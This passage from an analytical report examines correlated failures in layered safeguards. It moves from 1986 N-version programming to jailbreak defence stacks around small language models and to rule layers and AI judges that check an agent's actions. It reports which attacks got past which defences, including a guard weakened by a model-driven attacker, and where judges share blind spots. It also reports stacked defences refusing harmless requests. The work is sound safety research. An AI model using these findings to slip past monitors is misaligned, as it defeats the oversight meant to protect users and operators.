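
| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
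| Both programs fail | 0.01% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Independence prediction | 0.01% | 25% | 0.35% |

Within each kind of input, multiplying the programs' failure probabilities gives the exact probability that they fail together, but over all inputs the result is wrong by a factor of seven. The corresponding correlation (φ) is about 0.39, close to the 0.43 that Yang measured between two AI judges, so a correlation of that size can arise without shared training data or contact between the designers.

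By the same numbers, a program fails on 5.9% of inputs overall, but on 42.5% of the inputs on which its partner fails. The partner's failure is evidence that the input is hard, but it doesn't cause the program to fail.

Difficult inputs also limit how much adding programs helps. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical distribution of difficulty in which no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Voting among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but it would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently. Reaching a rate below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, compared with five under independence.

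If an input defeats more than half of all programs, majority voting makes failure on that input more likely. When 60% of programs fail on an input (θ = 0.6), a single program chosen at random has a 60% chance of failing, and a majority of three has a 64.8% chance. This particular danger doesn't apply to a filter and a monitor that can each block a request alone.

The model is much more useful for showing that a multiplied figure is too optimistic than for finding the right one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that estimating θ(x) would take many separately written programs, which no ordinary project has. Engineers have to measure the combined system instead. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand demands, they need about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure, and ten times as many for once in ten thousand.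 Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, even though such reliability was the main reason for multiplying.

### Making different things difficult

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same sort of process, so that the same inputs were hard for everyone. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method has its own difficulty, θA(x) and θB(x), and the chance of a joint failure becomes

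E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For instance, suppose half of all inputs involve geometry and half involve timing. Programs written by method A fail on 1% of the geometry inputs and 11% of the timing inputs, and programs written by method B do the reverse. Every program fails on 6% of inputs, so if failures were independent, any two programs would fail together on 0.36% of inputs. Instead, two programs written by method A fail together on 0.61% of inputs, while a program written by method A and one written by method B fail together on only 0.11%.

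This result is the best argument for deliberately varying how a developer builds its safeguards, rather than just hiring separate teams. But it shows only that varied methods can make programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. It doesn't guarantee that a different programming language or supplier will make different inputs difficult.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it for flaws. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the writer's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted from other sources. A ratio above one means that the two models share blind spots. The paper reports no new measurements, but it usefully points out that two organisations can meet every formal standard of independence and still license the same model.

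### Common causes and the beta factor

Safety engineers often describe shared failures more simply, by assuming a common cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from such a cause and therefore take out its twin as well. If each component fails with probability p, then to a close approximation

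P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.1% and the separate failures contribute 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so making the separate failures rarer would hardly reduce the total.

With only two components, a common cause and a spread of difficulty can produce the same joint failure rate. A third component helps to distinguish them. If the common cause disables every component, the joint failure rate stays at about 0.1% however many the engineers add. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, a third program would halve the joint failure rate, from 2.5% to 1.25%, because it has an even chance of failing on each hard input. In practice the two explanations can be hard to tell apart, because an input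 that nearly every programmer gets wrong has a difficulty close to 1, so an additional program would probably fail on it too.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 language models and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

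Comparing this excess of 3.7 times with the tenfold excess in 1986 is misleading, because an input that made fifteen programs fail counts the same as one that made two fail. Twenty-seven programs never failed. Among the 21 that did, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1). Many of those pairs were written by different companies' agents and in different programming languages.

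Most of these shared failures come from one geometric error. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will hold them. Ron and colleagues also found two conditions that were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, although Knight and Leveson had believed that their specification did not contribute to the common faults.

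Voting reduced the average number of failures here too, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been less than one. When two of the three programs had made the circle mistake, voting did not help on the inputs it affected.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested for shared failures on 224 programming-contest problems rather than a single geometry problem. They used twelve language models and five programming languages, discarded programs that failed basic tests, and compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, 71.8% did.

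In a simulation of majority voting, a program counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%.

The shortfall from 100% is hard to interpret because the calculation assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any test on a problem. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts a shortfall from uneven difficulty alone. The gap between 24% and 44% is more informative. All twelve models gained more from voting in groups of three when their partners were different models, which suggests that programs from the same model fail together for reasons beyond the difficulty of the problems. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

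Mixing models didn't always improve reliability. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 in groups of three, while the stronger of the two reached 0.98 alone. Programs that seemed to fail in different ways often had the same flaw. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, most of them due to the same mistaken shortcut.

Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer of these mistakes. But their remaining failures need not be independent. The programs of 1986 were very reliable, and their failures still weren't independent. Evidence conflicts on whether failures become more alike as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues in which better models made more similar errors.

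### Coincidence without a legacy

By the four questions, this is an unusually clear case of correlated failure, but it is not a compound disturbance. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, which the researchers could show because they had each program's separate failure rate. The programs shared hard inputs and some common mistakes, and those written by one language model seem to have shared more. The comparison with chance covered only how often the programs failed together. Nobody measured whether a joint failure did extra harm or took longer to repair, and the programs ran in a simulation, where there was no harm to measure.

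The student programs ran separately, so a wrong answer from program 20 could not cause program 3 to fail. Yet program 3 failed on 35% of the inputs on which program 20 failed, compared with 0.23% of inputs overall. An engineer who saw only those two figures could easily conclude that one failure was causing the other. To check, the engineer can hold the input fixed, force the first layer to fail or succeed, and compare how often the second layer fails. If it fails just as often either way, the correlation comes from the input.

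A small change could give such a system a legacy. In the UCLA experiment, as Knight and Leveson describe in their reply, a program that had failed could receive new internal values from the other versions. If the majority had been wrong, this repair would have copied the majority's error into a correct program, where it could have remained when the next input arrived.

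## Seven jailbreak defences around one language model

The student programs of 1986 ran on random inputs, and no program could change what another received. But defences around a language model face an attacker who searches for inputs that get past them, and some defences rewrite the prompt before the next one receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven such defences in work posted in August 2026 and revised in November. They measured how often the defences failed together, and also attacked the whole stack at once. Yang looked for earlier measurements of correlated failure inside a stack of AI defences and found only this one.

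### The defences and the attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Five of the seven defences can block one outright. A likelihood filter measures how improbable each short stretch of text is and blocks text that looks like gibberish. An anomaly filter looks for other surface oddities. Two probes, which are simple classifiers, take the model's internal activity as input and flag patterns typical of harmful requests. One uses activity from the middle of the network and the other from nearer its start. The guard is a separate language model, Llama Guard 3, which classifies both the prompt and the reply as safe or unsafe.

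The other two change what the model generates. The priming prompt is extra text that nudges the model towards refusing. The aggregator makes several copies of the prompt, each with some characters changed at random, and collects a reply to each. It then returns one reply from the majority, whether refusals or answers. This should help against jailbreaks that depend on their exact wording, because changing a few characters would break them.

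Alotaibi and Ahmed chose this stack for measurement and do not recommend deploying it. They put it around two small open models from 2023: Vicuna-7B, which refuses relatively few requests, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses readily. For each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, an automated search tried hundreds of fluent rewordings. They ran the search separately against each defence and against the bare model, and repeated everything three times with different random seeds. A separate language model, not used in the search, graded the replies.

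Against Vicuna with no defence, 74% of the attacks succeeded. Five of the defences left the success rate between 72% and 75%. The aggregator lowered it to 65% and the guard to 3%. These rates apply only to this type of attack. The likelihood filter stopped none of the fluent prompts, but it blocked every prompt from another type of attack, whose text looks like gibberish.

### Requests, prompts and stacks

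A request is what the attacker wants, and a prompt is one wording of it, so defences "failing together" can mean several things. A researcher can attack two defences separately and check whether the same requests get past both. The researcher can also give both defences the same prompt and check whether both fail, which is the situation the two-layer formula describes. Developers mostly want to know how often an attack on the assembled stack succeeds. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three and found that none is a safe substitute for another.

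### Two attacks on a model with no defence

When the researchers attacked the defences separately, the same requests tended to get past all of them. Among the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values suggest a serious shared weakness, and all are higher than the 0.43 that Yang found between two AI judges.

But the researchers also compared the three runs against bare Vicuna. The three pairs of runs had φ values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. These runs had no defence, so their agreement can only have come from the requests, the attack and the grading. Of the fifteen pairs of defences, five had a φ above 0.62 and ten below. The highest was only 0.026 above it, much less than the spread among the three bare-model values.

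Two different defences therefore failed together about as consistently as two undefended copies of the model. The searches against the defences also started from prompts that had already worked on the bare model, which should, if anything, have made their results more alike. The failures were still far from independent, but this comparison means that a φ of 0.6 can't be used as evidence that the two defences share a blind spot.

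Much of the correlation comes from the requests themselves, as the theory of difficulty would predict. When the researchers controlled for how often each request had succeeded against bare Vicuna, the average φ among the fifteen pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Using a statistical model fitted to all the runs, they estimated the contribution of difficulty at 83%.

On Llama-2, holding difficulty constant removed only 34% of the association. Part of the difference may be measurement error. Three runs per request give a crude measure of difficulty, especially on Llama-2, where only about 15% of attacks on the bare model succeeded. Adjusting for a crude measure removes only some of the effect of difficulty, and the rest looks like something the defences share. Either way, a developer could not assume that the 71% figure holds for another model.

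The comparison with no defence was also unusable on Llama-2, because the three bare-model values (0.50, 0.24 and 0.17) varied too much to give a stable baseline for the pairs. After two runs the researchers had only the 0.50, and no pair of defences exceeded it, which would have confirmed the Vicuna result. That confirmation did not hold after the third run. Anyone who repeats this kind of study needs more than two runs of the attack.

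Pairs that include the guard had very low φ on Vicuna, between 0.01 and 0.11. However, φ can't exceed about 0.11 when one defence fails on 3% of requests and the other on 72%, and the guard and the likelihood filter reached that ceiling. Practically every request that got past the guard also got past the filter, so the filter added almost nothing to the guard despite the low φ.

The grading is a weaker part of the study. One automated grader supplied nearly all the labels, and its verdict changed 4.7% of the time when it graded the same reply twice. It also sometimes declined to grade a reply, mostly when the attack had worked, and a second grader from another developer settled those cases. One of the two researchers then labelled 618 replies, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and found more successful attacks than the grader had. When those labels replace the grader's,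 no pair without the guard exceeds the bare-model φ, so the main result holds with either set of labels.

### Defences that do nothing look identical

The researchers put the 800 final prompts from one run of the searches through every defence to see whether defences fail on the same prompt. The φ between pairs now ranged from 0.02 to exactly 1, the value for the likelihood filter and the early probe.

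Neither the filter nor the early probe blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both therefore passed on Vicuna's own reply every time, which gave them a φ of 1 with each other and with undefended Vicuna. This explanation is simpler than the geometry mistake that the AI-written programs shared.

Four of the seven defences were nearly indistinguishable from no defence on these prompts, which limits what the study can show about shared blind spots. Testing whether two defences miss the same attacks requires both to stop some attacks, and most pairs in this stack didn't meet that condition. The finding that no pair exceeded the bare-model level may therefore be weak evidence about safeguards that work.

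A high blocking rate also doesn't prove that a defence is working. On Llama-2 the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), yet its failures still matched the undefended model's almost perfectly, with a φ of 0.965. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed against the undefended model anyway. A developer who saw only the blocking rate would greatly overrate the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed sensibly recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison.

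Only the guard clearly worked, and how well it worked depended on the attacker. The researchers tried another type of attack on Vicuna, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompts.

| Attack success on Vicuna | Original attack | Attack by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 22% |
| Guard | 3% | 19% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |

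The new attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the original, which probably explains why it usually did worse. That can't explain why it did better against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the rewritten requests looked harmless to the guard, whereas it detected the original attack's prompts as jailbreaks.

The table supports using several layers for a reason that φ does not capture. The priming prompt was useless against the original attack but was the best defence against the other, and the guard was nearly the reverse. A developer who had tested only the original attack would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt. Differences between layers may appear only when the attacker changes method, so a correlation measured under one attack can understate the value of a second layer.

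### The parts and the assembled stack

Developers often have test results for each defence but not for the stack. They can estimate the stack's failure rate from these results by counting the requests that got past every layer when each was attacked separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this estimate and then attacked the assembled stacks to check it. The results for Vicuna, over 300 attempts per stack, are as follows.

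| Stack | Attack on assembled stack | Estimate from the parts | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The guard makes the full stack's rates too low for the comparison in that row to be informative. In the other five rows, the attack succeeded more often than estimated, by 10 percentage points for the six layers and by about 7 to 9 for the pairs. The gap had the same sign in all fifteen separate comparisons, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interactions between the layers, which testing each layer alone cannot reveal.

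If so, this would be a real amplifying interaction in a stack of safeguards, found by comparing the result with a sensible prediction. But the paper's figures suggest a simpler explanation that it does not test.

Imagine a stack of two layers that do nothing at all. An attack on this stack is just an attack on bare Vicuna, so it succeeds on 74% of requests. The estimate from the parts is different, because it counts a request only if two separate attacks both succeed on it. The attack involves chance, and some requests that fall in one run survive the next. With a success rate of 0.74 and a φ of 0.62 between runs, the two-layer formula gives the share of requests on which both runs succeed:

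0.74 × 0.74 + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

The estimate for the imaginary stack would therefore be 67%, about 7 points too low, even though it has no working layers that could interact. The estimates for the first three pairs in the table were 65%, 67% and 67%, with gaps of 7 to 9 points. Each defence in these pairs barely changed the success rate on its own, so the pairs closely resemble the imaginary stack.

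In the fourth pair, the aggregator lowered the attack success rate, but the anomaly filter did nothing. The pair should therefore perform like the aggregator alone, and it did, with a success rate of 66% against the aggregator's 65%. The estimate from the parts was lower only because it also required a separate attack on the ineffective filter to succeed on the same request.

For six layers, the same calculation requires assuming how difficulty varies among the requests. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, six separate attacks on bare Vicuna would all succeed on about 56% of requests, 18 points below the success rate of a single attack. The gap for the real six-layer stack was only 10 points, so chance differences between runs could account for all of it.

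The layers may still have affected one another under attack, but the gap is poor evidence that they did. A better sign of harmful interaction would be a stack that performs worse than its best layer. The four pairs let through 0 to 3 points more than their better member did alone, well within the margin of error. The six-layer stack let through 7 points less than its best member did alone.

The size and sign of the gap also depend on the details of the experiment. In the first version of the study, the estimate for the six layers was 19%, and the attack on the assembled stack never succeeded because the search found no prompt that satisfied all six defences at once. The gap changed sign in the revised version, after the researchers ran the attack three times instead of once and set the filters' thresholds on different text, which made the anomaly filter much weaker.

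Whatever the cause, developers should not rely on an estimate calculated from the individual layers. Such an estimate assumes that an attacker must beat each layer separately, but the attacker needs only one prompt that works against the whole stack. Each extra layer lowers the estimate a little, even if it stops no attacks.

### Harmless requests that only the whole stack refused

The defences' handling of harmless requests gives much better evidence of interaction. The benchmark includes 100 harmless requests on subjects that match the harmful ones. The researchers counted a false refusal whenever a harmless request got no answer, whether a defence blocked it or Vicuna declined it.

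| | Harmless requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bare Vicuna | 8 |
| Likelihood filter | 8 |
| Anomaly filter | 8 |
| Early probe | 15 |
| Aggregator | 20 |
| Middle probe | 26 |
| Guard | 26 |
| Priming prompt | 39 |
| At least one of the seven, tested separately | 60 |
| Assembled stack | 83 |

A single layer is enough to refuse a request, so the stack should refuse at least the 60 requests that some layer refused alone. If the layers don't affect one another, it should refuse only those. The full stack refused all 60, plus 23 of the 40 requests that Vicuna had answered behind each defence separately.

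Luck in the search for prompts, which undermined the evidence from the attacks, cannot explain the results for harmless requests, because nobody was searching for prompts. Each harmless request had the same wording in all three runs, so their identical results hardly count as three confirmations. A separate sample of 400 harmless requests that sound risky is a more useful check. At least one defence refused 90% of these when the researchers tested the defences separately, and the assembled stack refused 398 of the 400.

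The stack refused 83 of the 100 requests. If all seven defences inherit the same 8 refusals from Vicuna, as they did in the first version of the study, independence predicts only about 68. Treating the rates in the table as fully independent predicts 81, but that counts Vicuna's 8 refusals seven times. The prediction of 81 is close to 83 by coincidence, and using it would hide the interaction between the defences.

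Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the layers changing one another's inputs. The priming prompt nudges Vicuna towards refusing by changing the context in which it reads a request. The aggregator then sends Vicuna several slightly garbled copies of the request. Vicuna might answer a garbled request without the priming prompt, or a clear request with it, but refuse most of the garbled copies when the prompt is present. The aggregator would then return a refusal. These two defences also change the internal activity that the probes measure.

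This account is plausible, but the interaction doesn't require the guard. Without it, the stack still refused 82 harmless requests, although the other six defences had refused only 56 between them when tested separately. A direct test would remove the priming prompt or the aggregator and count the refusals again, much as the loggers at Routt removed the fallen timber before the fire.

The order of the layers probably matters too. The researchers used one fixed order, with the filters that need little compute first and the defences that alter generation last. They describe the same seven defences in another order as a different system, so the 23 extra refusals apply to this order and this model. Llama-2 could not serve as a second test. It refused half of the harmless requests even without defences. With the full stack it refused all 100, as did at least one of the defences when the researchers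 tested them separately.

### How much the choice of stack matters

On Vicuna, the guard alone let through 3% of the original attacks and refused 26 harmless requests. All seven defences together let through 2% and refused 83. The six other defences added almost no protection against this attack and made the model nearly useless.

Other stacks do far better. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared combinations of fifteen defences and dropped the defences that most damaged ordinary answers before building final stacks. Their most protective stack has six defences, including one that modifies the user's prompt. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut successful attacks by at least 96% and wrongly refused about 8% of 250 harmless prompts. A lighter stack of two input filters refused only 1.2%. Without defences, neither model refused any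 of these prompts.

Layering also helped more in those tests. Two guard models that check replies reduced successful attacks by 67% and 71% separately and by 84% together. Unlike most of the defences around Vicuna, both guards stopped many attacks on their own, so each could catch attacks the other missed. But the attacks were probably easier to stop, because Luo and Han had selected them for their success against undefended models.

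Those six defences may have interacted even though the refusal rate was only 8%. Luo and Han chose the best defences for each stage and then combined them, and they warn that a defence that modifies the prompt may change how a later guard behaves. Defences can also interact with the model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that the same defence can cause many false refusals on one model and few on another.

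Alotaibi and Ahmed may have seen a case of this on Llama-2, where the aggregator seemed to help the attacker. The attack succeeded on 42% of prompts against the bare model and on 53% of the same prompts against the model behind the aggregator. Changing a few characters may have disrupted Llama-2's tendency to refuse rather than the jailbreak, so that most of the copies got an answer. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09), and it disappeared on a different set of prompts.

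Luo and Han's two target models are small and more than three years old, and today's strongest models would behave differently. Newer models are also harder to study this way. When Luo and Han tried their attacks on the most advanced commercial models, almost none succeeded, which left too few failures to compare. The guard and Llama-2 presented the same problem on a smaller scale. Correlation is therefore harder to measure in strong safeguards, where developers most need to know it because the rare joint failures may do the most harm.

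### Changed inputs without lasting damage

The extra refusals bring this case closer to a linked disturbance than the programs of 1986 were. The priming prompt and the aggregator left behind an altered prompt or context, which apparently changed what happened at later stages. But both were working as intended rather than failing, and the combination turned innocent users away.

The alteration also lasted for only one request. The next user's prompt reached the stack in its original condition, so there was no recovery window. A compound disturbance would need an effect that carried over to later requests, such as an attack that corrupted the guard's settings or a flood of false refusals that led the developer to switch a layer off.

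## Rules and language-model judges that check an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a company's database. It can delete a live database or publish a password in a single step, and the damage may be permanent before anyone notices. Developers therefore often have one or more safeguards check each action the agent proposes, and the action runs only if none of them stops it.

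The seven jailbreak defences all surrounded the same language model, but safeguards for agents can differ more. One may be a list of fixed rules that block any command containing a dangerous pattern, and another may be a separate language model, called a judge, that assesses the command. Yang measured how often such rules and judges miss the same actions.

### Twenty-nine joint misses and seven

Yang collected verdicts from a rule layer and four language-model judges on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. The rule layer had 174 rules, each a text pattern. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each layer could allow an action, attach a warning, block it or send it to a human for review. Yang assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, so the checks had to work without its cooperation. But nobody rewrote the actions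 to get past these particular layers.

Haiku and Opus were the pair of judges with a φ of about 0.43. Each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%), and both missed the same 29 (5.2%), where 6 would be expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed more actions than either judge alone (13.4%), but the rules and Opus both missed only 7 of the same actions (1.3%), close to the 8 expected under independence. Adding Haiku to Opus catches 30 of Opus's 59 misses, while adding the rules catches 52.

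### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts a joint failure rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

n = ln(P joint) / ln(g)

Here P joint is the joint failure rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If k independent layers each miss a share g of cases, they all miss a share g^k, and the logarithms recover k. For Haiku and Opus,

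n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32

so the two judges are worth about 1.3 independent layers. The rules and Opus score 2.06, slightly above 2 because they failed together a little less often than predicted. The count rises with independence, whereas the beta factor rises with shared failure.

The count also has a minimum value, which is often above 1. If one layer misses 5% of cases and another misses 20%, they can both miss at most 5%, and at that point the worse layer adds nothing. But g is √(0.05 × 0.2), or 10%, so n is still ln(0.05) / ln(0.1), or 1.3. Haiku and Opus have almost the same score, but for them it means a modest benefit, because their miss rates are equal and their minimum is therefore 1.

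The table gives the count for several stacks. Some figures differ from those above because an action that a layer sent to a human counts here as a miss, since nothing had stopped it yet.

| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
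| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

All four judges together let through 19 actions, more than the rules combined with any single judge (7 to 14). The count in the last row is very uncertain because it is based on two joint misses.

Using judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge scored between 1.34 and 1.44, while pairs of Claude judges scored between 1.22 and 1.32. That small advantage is doubtful because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection that didn't record the model version. Yang then tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions and recorded the version on every call. DeepSeek scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with the other four judges, about the same as two Claude models, but 1.83 when paired with the rules.

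Yang had requested Claude Opus 5, but the service used Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches, and in most of those batches only one field in the call records showed the substitution. Yang later repeated the collection with fixed model versions. Some individual miss rates changed greatly. For example, Sonnet 4.6 missed 4% of the actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 17%. Pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and pairs of the rules and one judge scored between 1.88 and 2.18. The contrast between the two kinds of pair seems much more stable than the accuracy of any one judge.

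### A more accurate layer that added nothing

A safeguard's accuracy on its own, which is what developers usually report, can be a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Yang gave the rule layer an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The pack caught none of the actions that any three of the four judges had all let through. Nearly all its new catches were cloud commands that all four judges had already caught.

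A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions when used alone, but it still caught two or three of the actions that each trio of judges had let through. The original rules caught 17 to 28 of those, and a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

The pack improved the rules on cases that were easy for the judges, so the rules and the judges became slightly more alike. A developer should therefore count the actions a new layer catches that the existing layers miss. Results from one pack can't show that better rules are always redundant.

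### When a human gets the hard cases

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human, while the other layers sent between 2 and 17. If sending an action to a human counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions and was easily the best judge. If it doesn't, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% and was an ordinary judge.

Counting referrals as catches also made GPT-5.5 look like a more valuable addition to the three Claude judges. By that count, it caught 21 actions that they had all missed, but it blocked only 13 of these and referred the other 8. Yang says the choice of whether to count referrals reversed five conclusions, though some of them only became weaker or stronger. In all five, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better.

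The right way to count referrals depends on the company, because a referral helps a great deal if a careful reviewer reads it before the action runs, and not at all if nobody does. Yang's study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the 47 actions reviewers would have stopped.

### Rules outside their own territory

The 1,119 actions came from three sets. The developers had tuned the rules on the first set and added rules whenever the second set exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two sets. The third set covered cloud accounts, software deployment and similar work that the rules were not designed for, and there they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 53%.

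Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses half of all dangerous actions will let through about half of what the other misses. On the second set, with referrals counted as misses, stacks of rules and one judge did significantly better than stacks of two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons. On the third set, the stacks with rules let through fewer actions in only one of the 12. The rules' large advantage in the combined results therefore comes mostly from familiar kinds of action.

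Combining the sets may also make the rules look more independent of the judges than they are. The rules did worst on the cloud actions, where most of the judges did better than usual, and this difference between sets offsets any tendency to fail together within a set. An odds ratio of 1 means that a miss by one layer doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other. For the rules and Sonnet, the odds ratio was 0.72 in the combined data but 1.74 when Yang compared actions only within the same set. For the rules and Opus, it rose from 0.86 to 2.18. None of the four within-set values was statistically significant, but all were above 1.

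Yang also tested whether the rules and the judges were independent. Failing to find a correlation isn't enough to show independence, because a small study can easily miss one. Before running the test, Yang chose an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 as close enough to independence. No pairing of the rules with a judge passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to about 10, which is compatible with anything from a negative correlation to a strong positive one. All four pairings passed an easier test, but Yang disregarded it because two judges whose failures were clearly correlated also passed.

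The results were less favourable on another team's collection of risky commands. Each layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules were again less correlated with the judges than the judges were with one another, but still far from independent of them.

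### Hard for whom?

Some of the judges' joint misses must come from actions that are hard for any judge. To estimate how many, Yang scored each action's difficulty by the share of layers outside the pair under study that missed it. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess joint misses if referrals counted as catches, and 62% if they counted as misses. Adding the rules to the score lowered these figures to 32% and 48%. The rules made the score less informative because an action that their patterns miss isn't necessarily hard for a language model.

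The higher figures aren't necessarily better. If every judge had learned the same mistaken idea about some kind of command, they would all miss it, and the method would count it as difficult. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove more generally, in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, that any pattern of joint failures, however strong, is consistent with models that fail independently if the analyst's account of difficulty is flexible enough. Records of which model failed on which case therefore can't separate difficulty from a shared blind spot without some outside assumption.

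One way round the problem is to measure difficulty with people instead of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question. The average φ between judges was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

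9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The result is similar to Yang's, although the two measure different quantities. A majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them and found that this disagreement explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups.

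Kohli's judges therefore failed together mostly for reasons that human disagreement doesn't capture. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. So their shared failures probably didn't come only from disputed questions, where the "right" answer is just the majority's opinion and several judges could reasonably reject it. Something about the models themselves probably made them fail together, although the study can't identify it.

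### Is shared training data the cause?

Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of public text, which is an obvious possible cause of correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible explanations. The three models have all of these in common, so their errors alone can't show which one matters.

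In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. The 60% figure isn't comparable with φ because it measures how alike the errors are, not how often both models fail.

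On that leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. In the study's regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On a second leaderboard, of 349 mostly open models, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture added about 8, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Kim and colleagues did not test the effect of shared training data.

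Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

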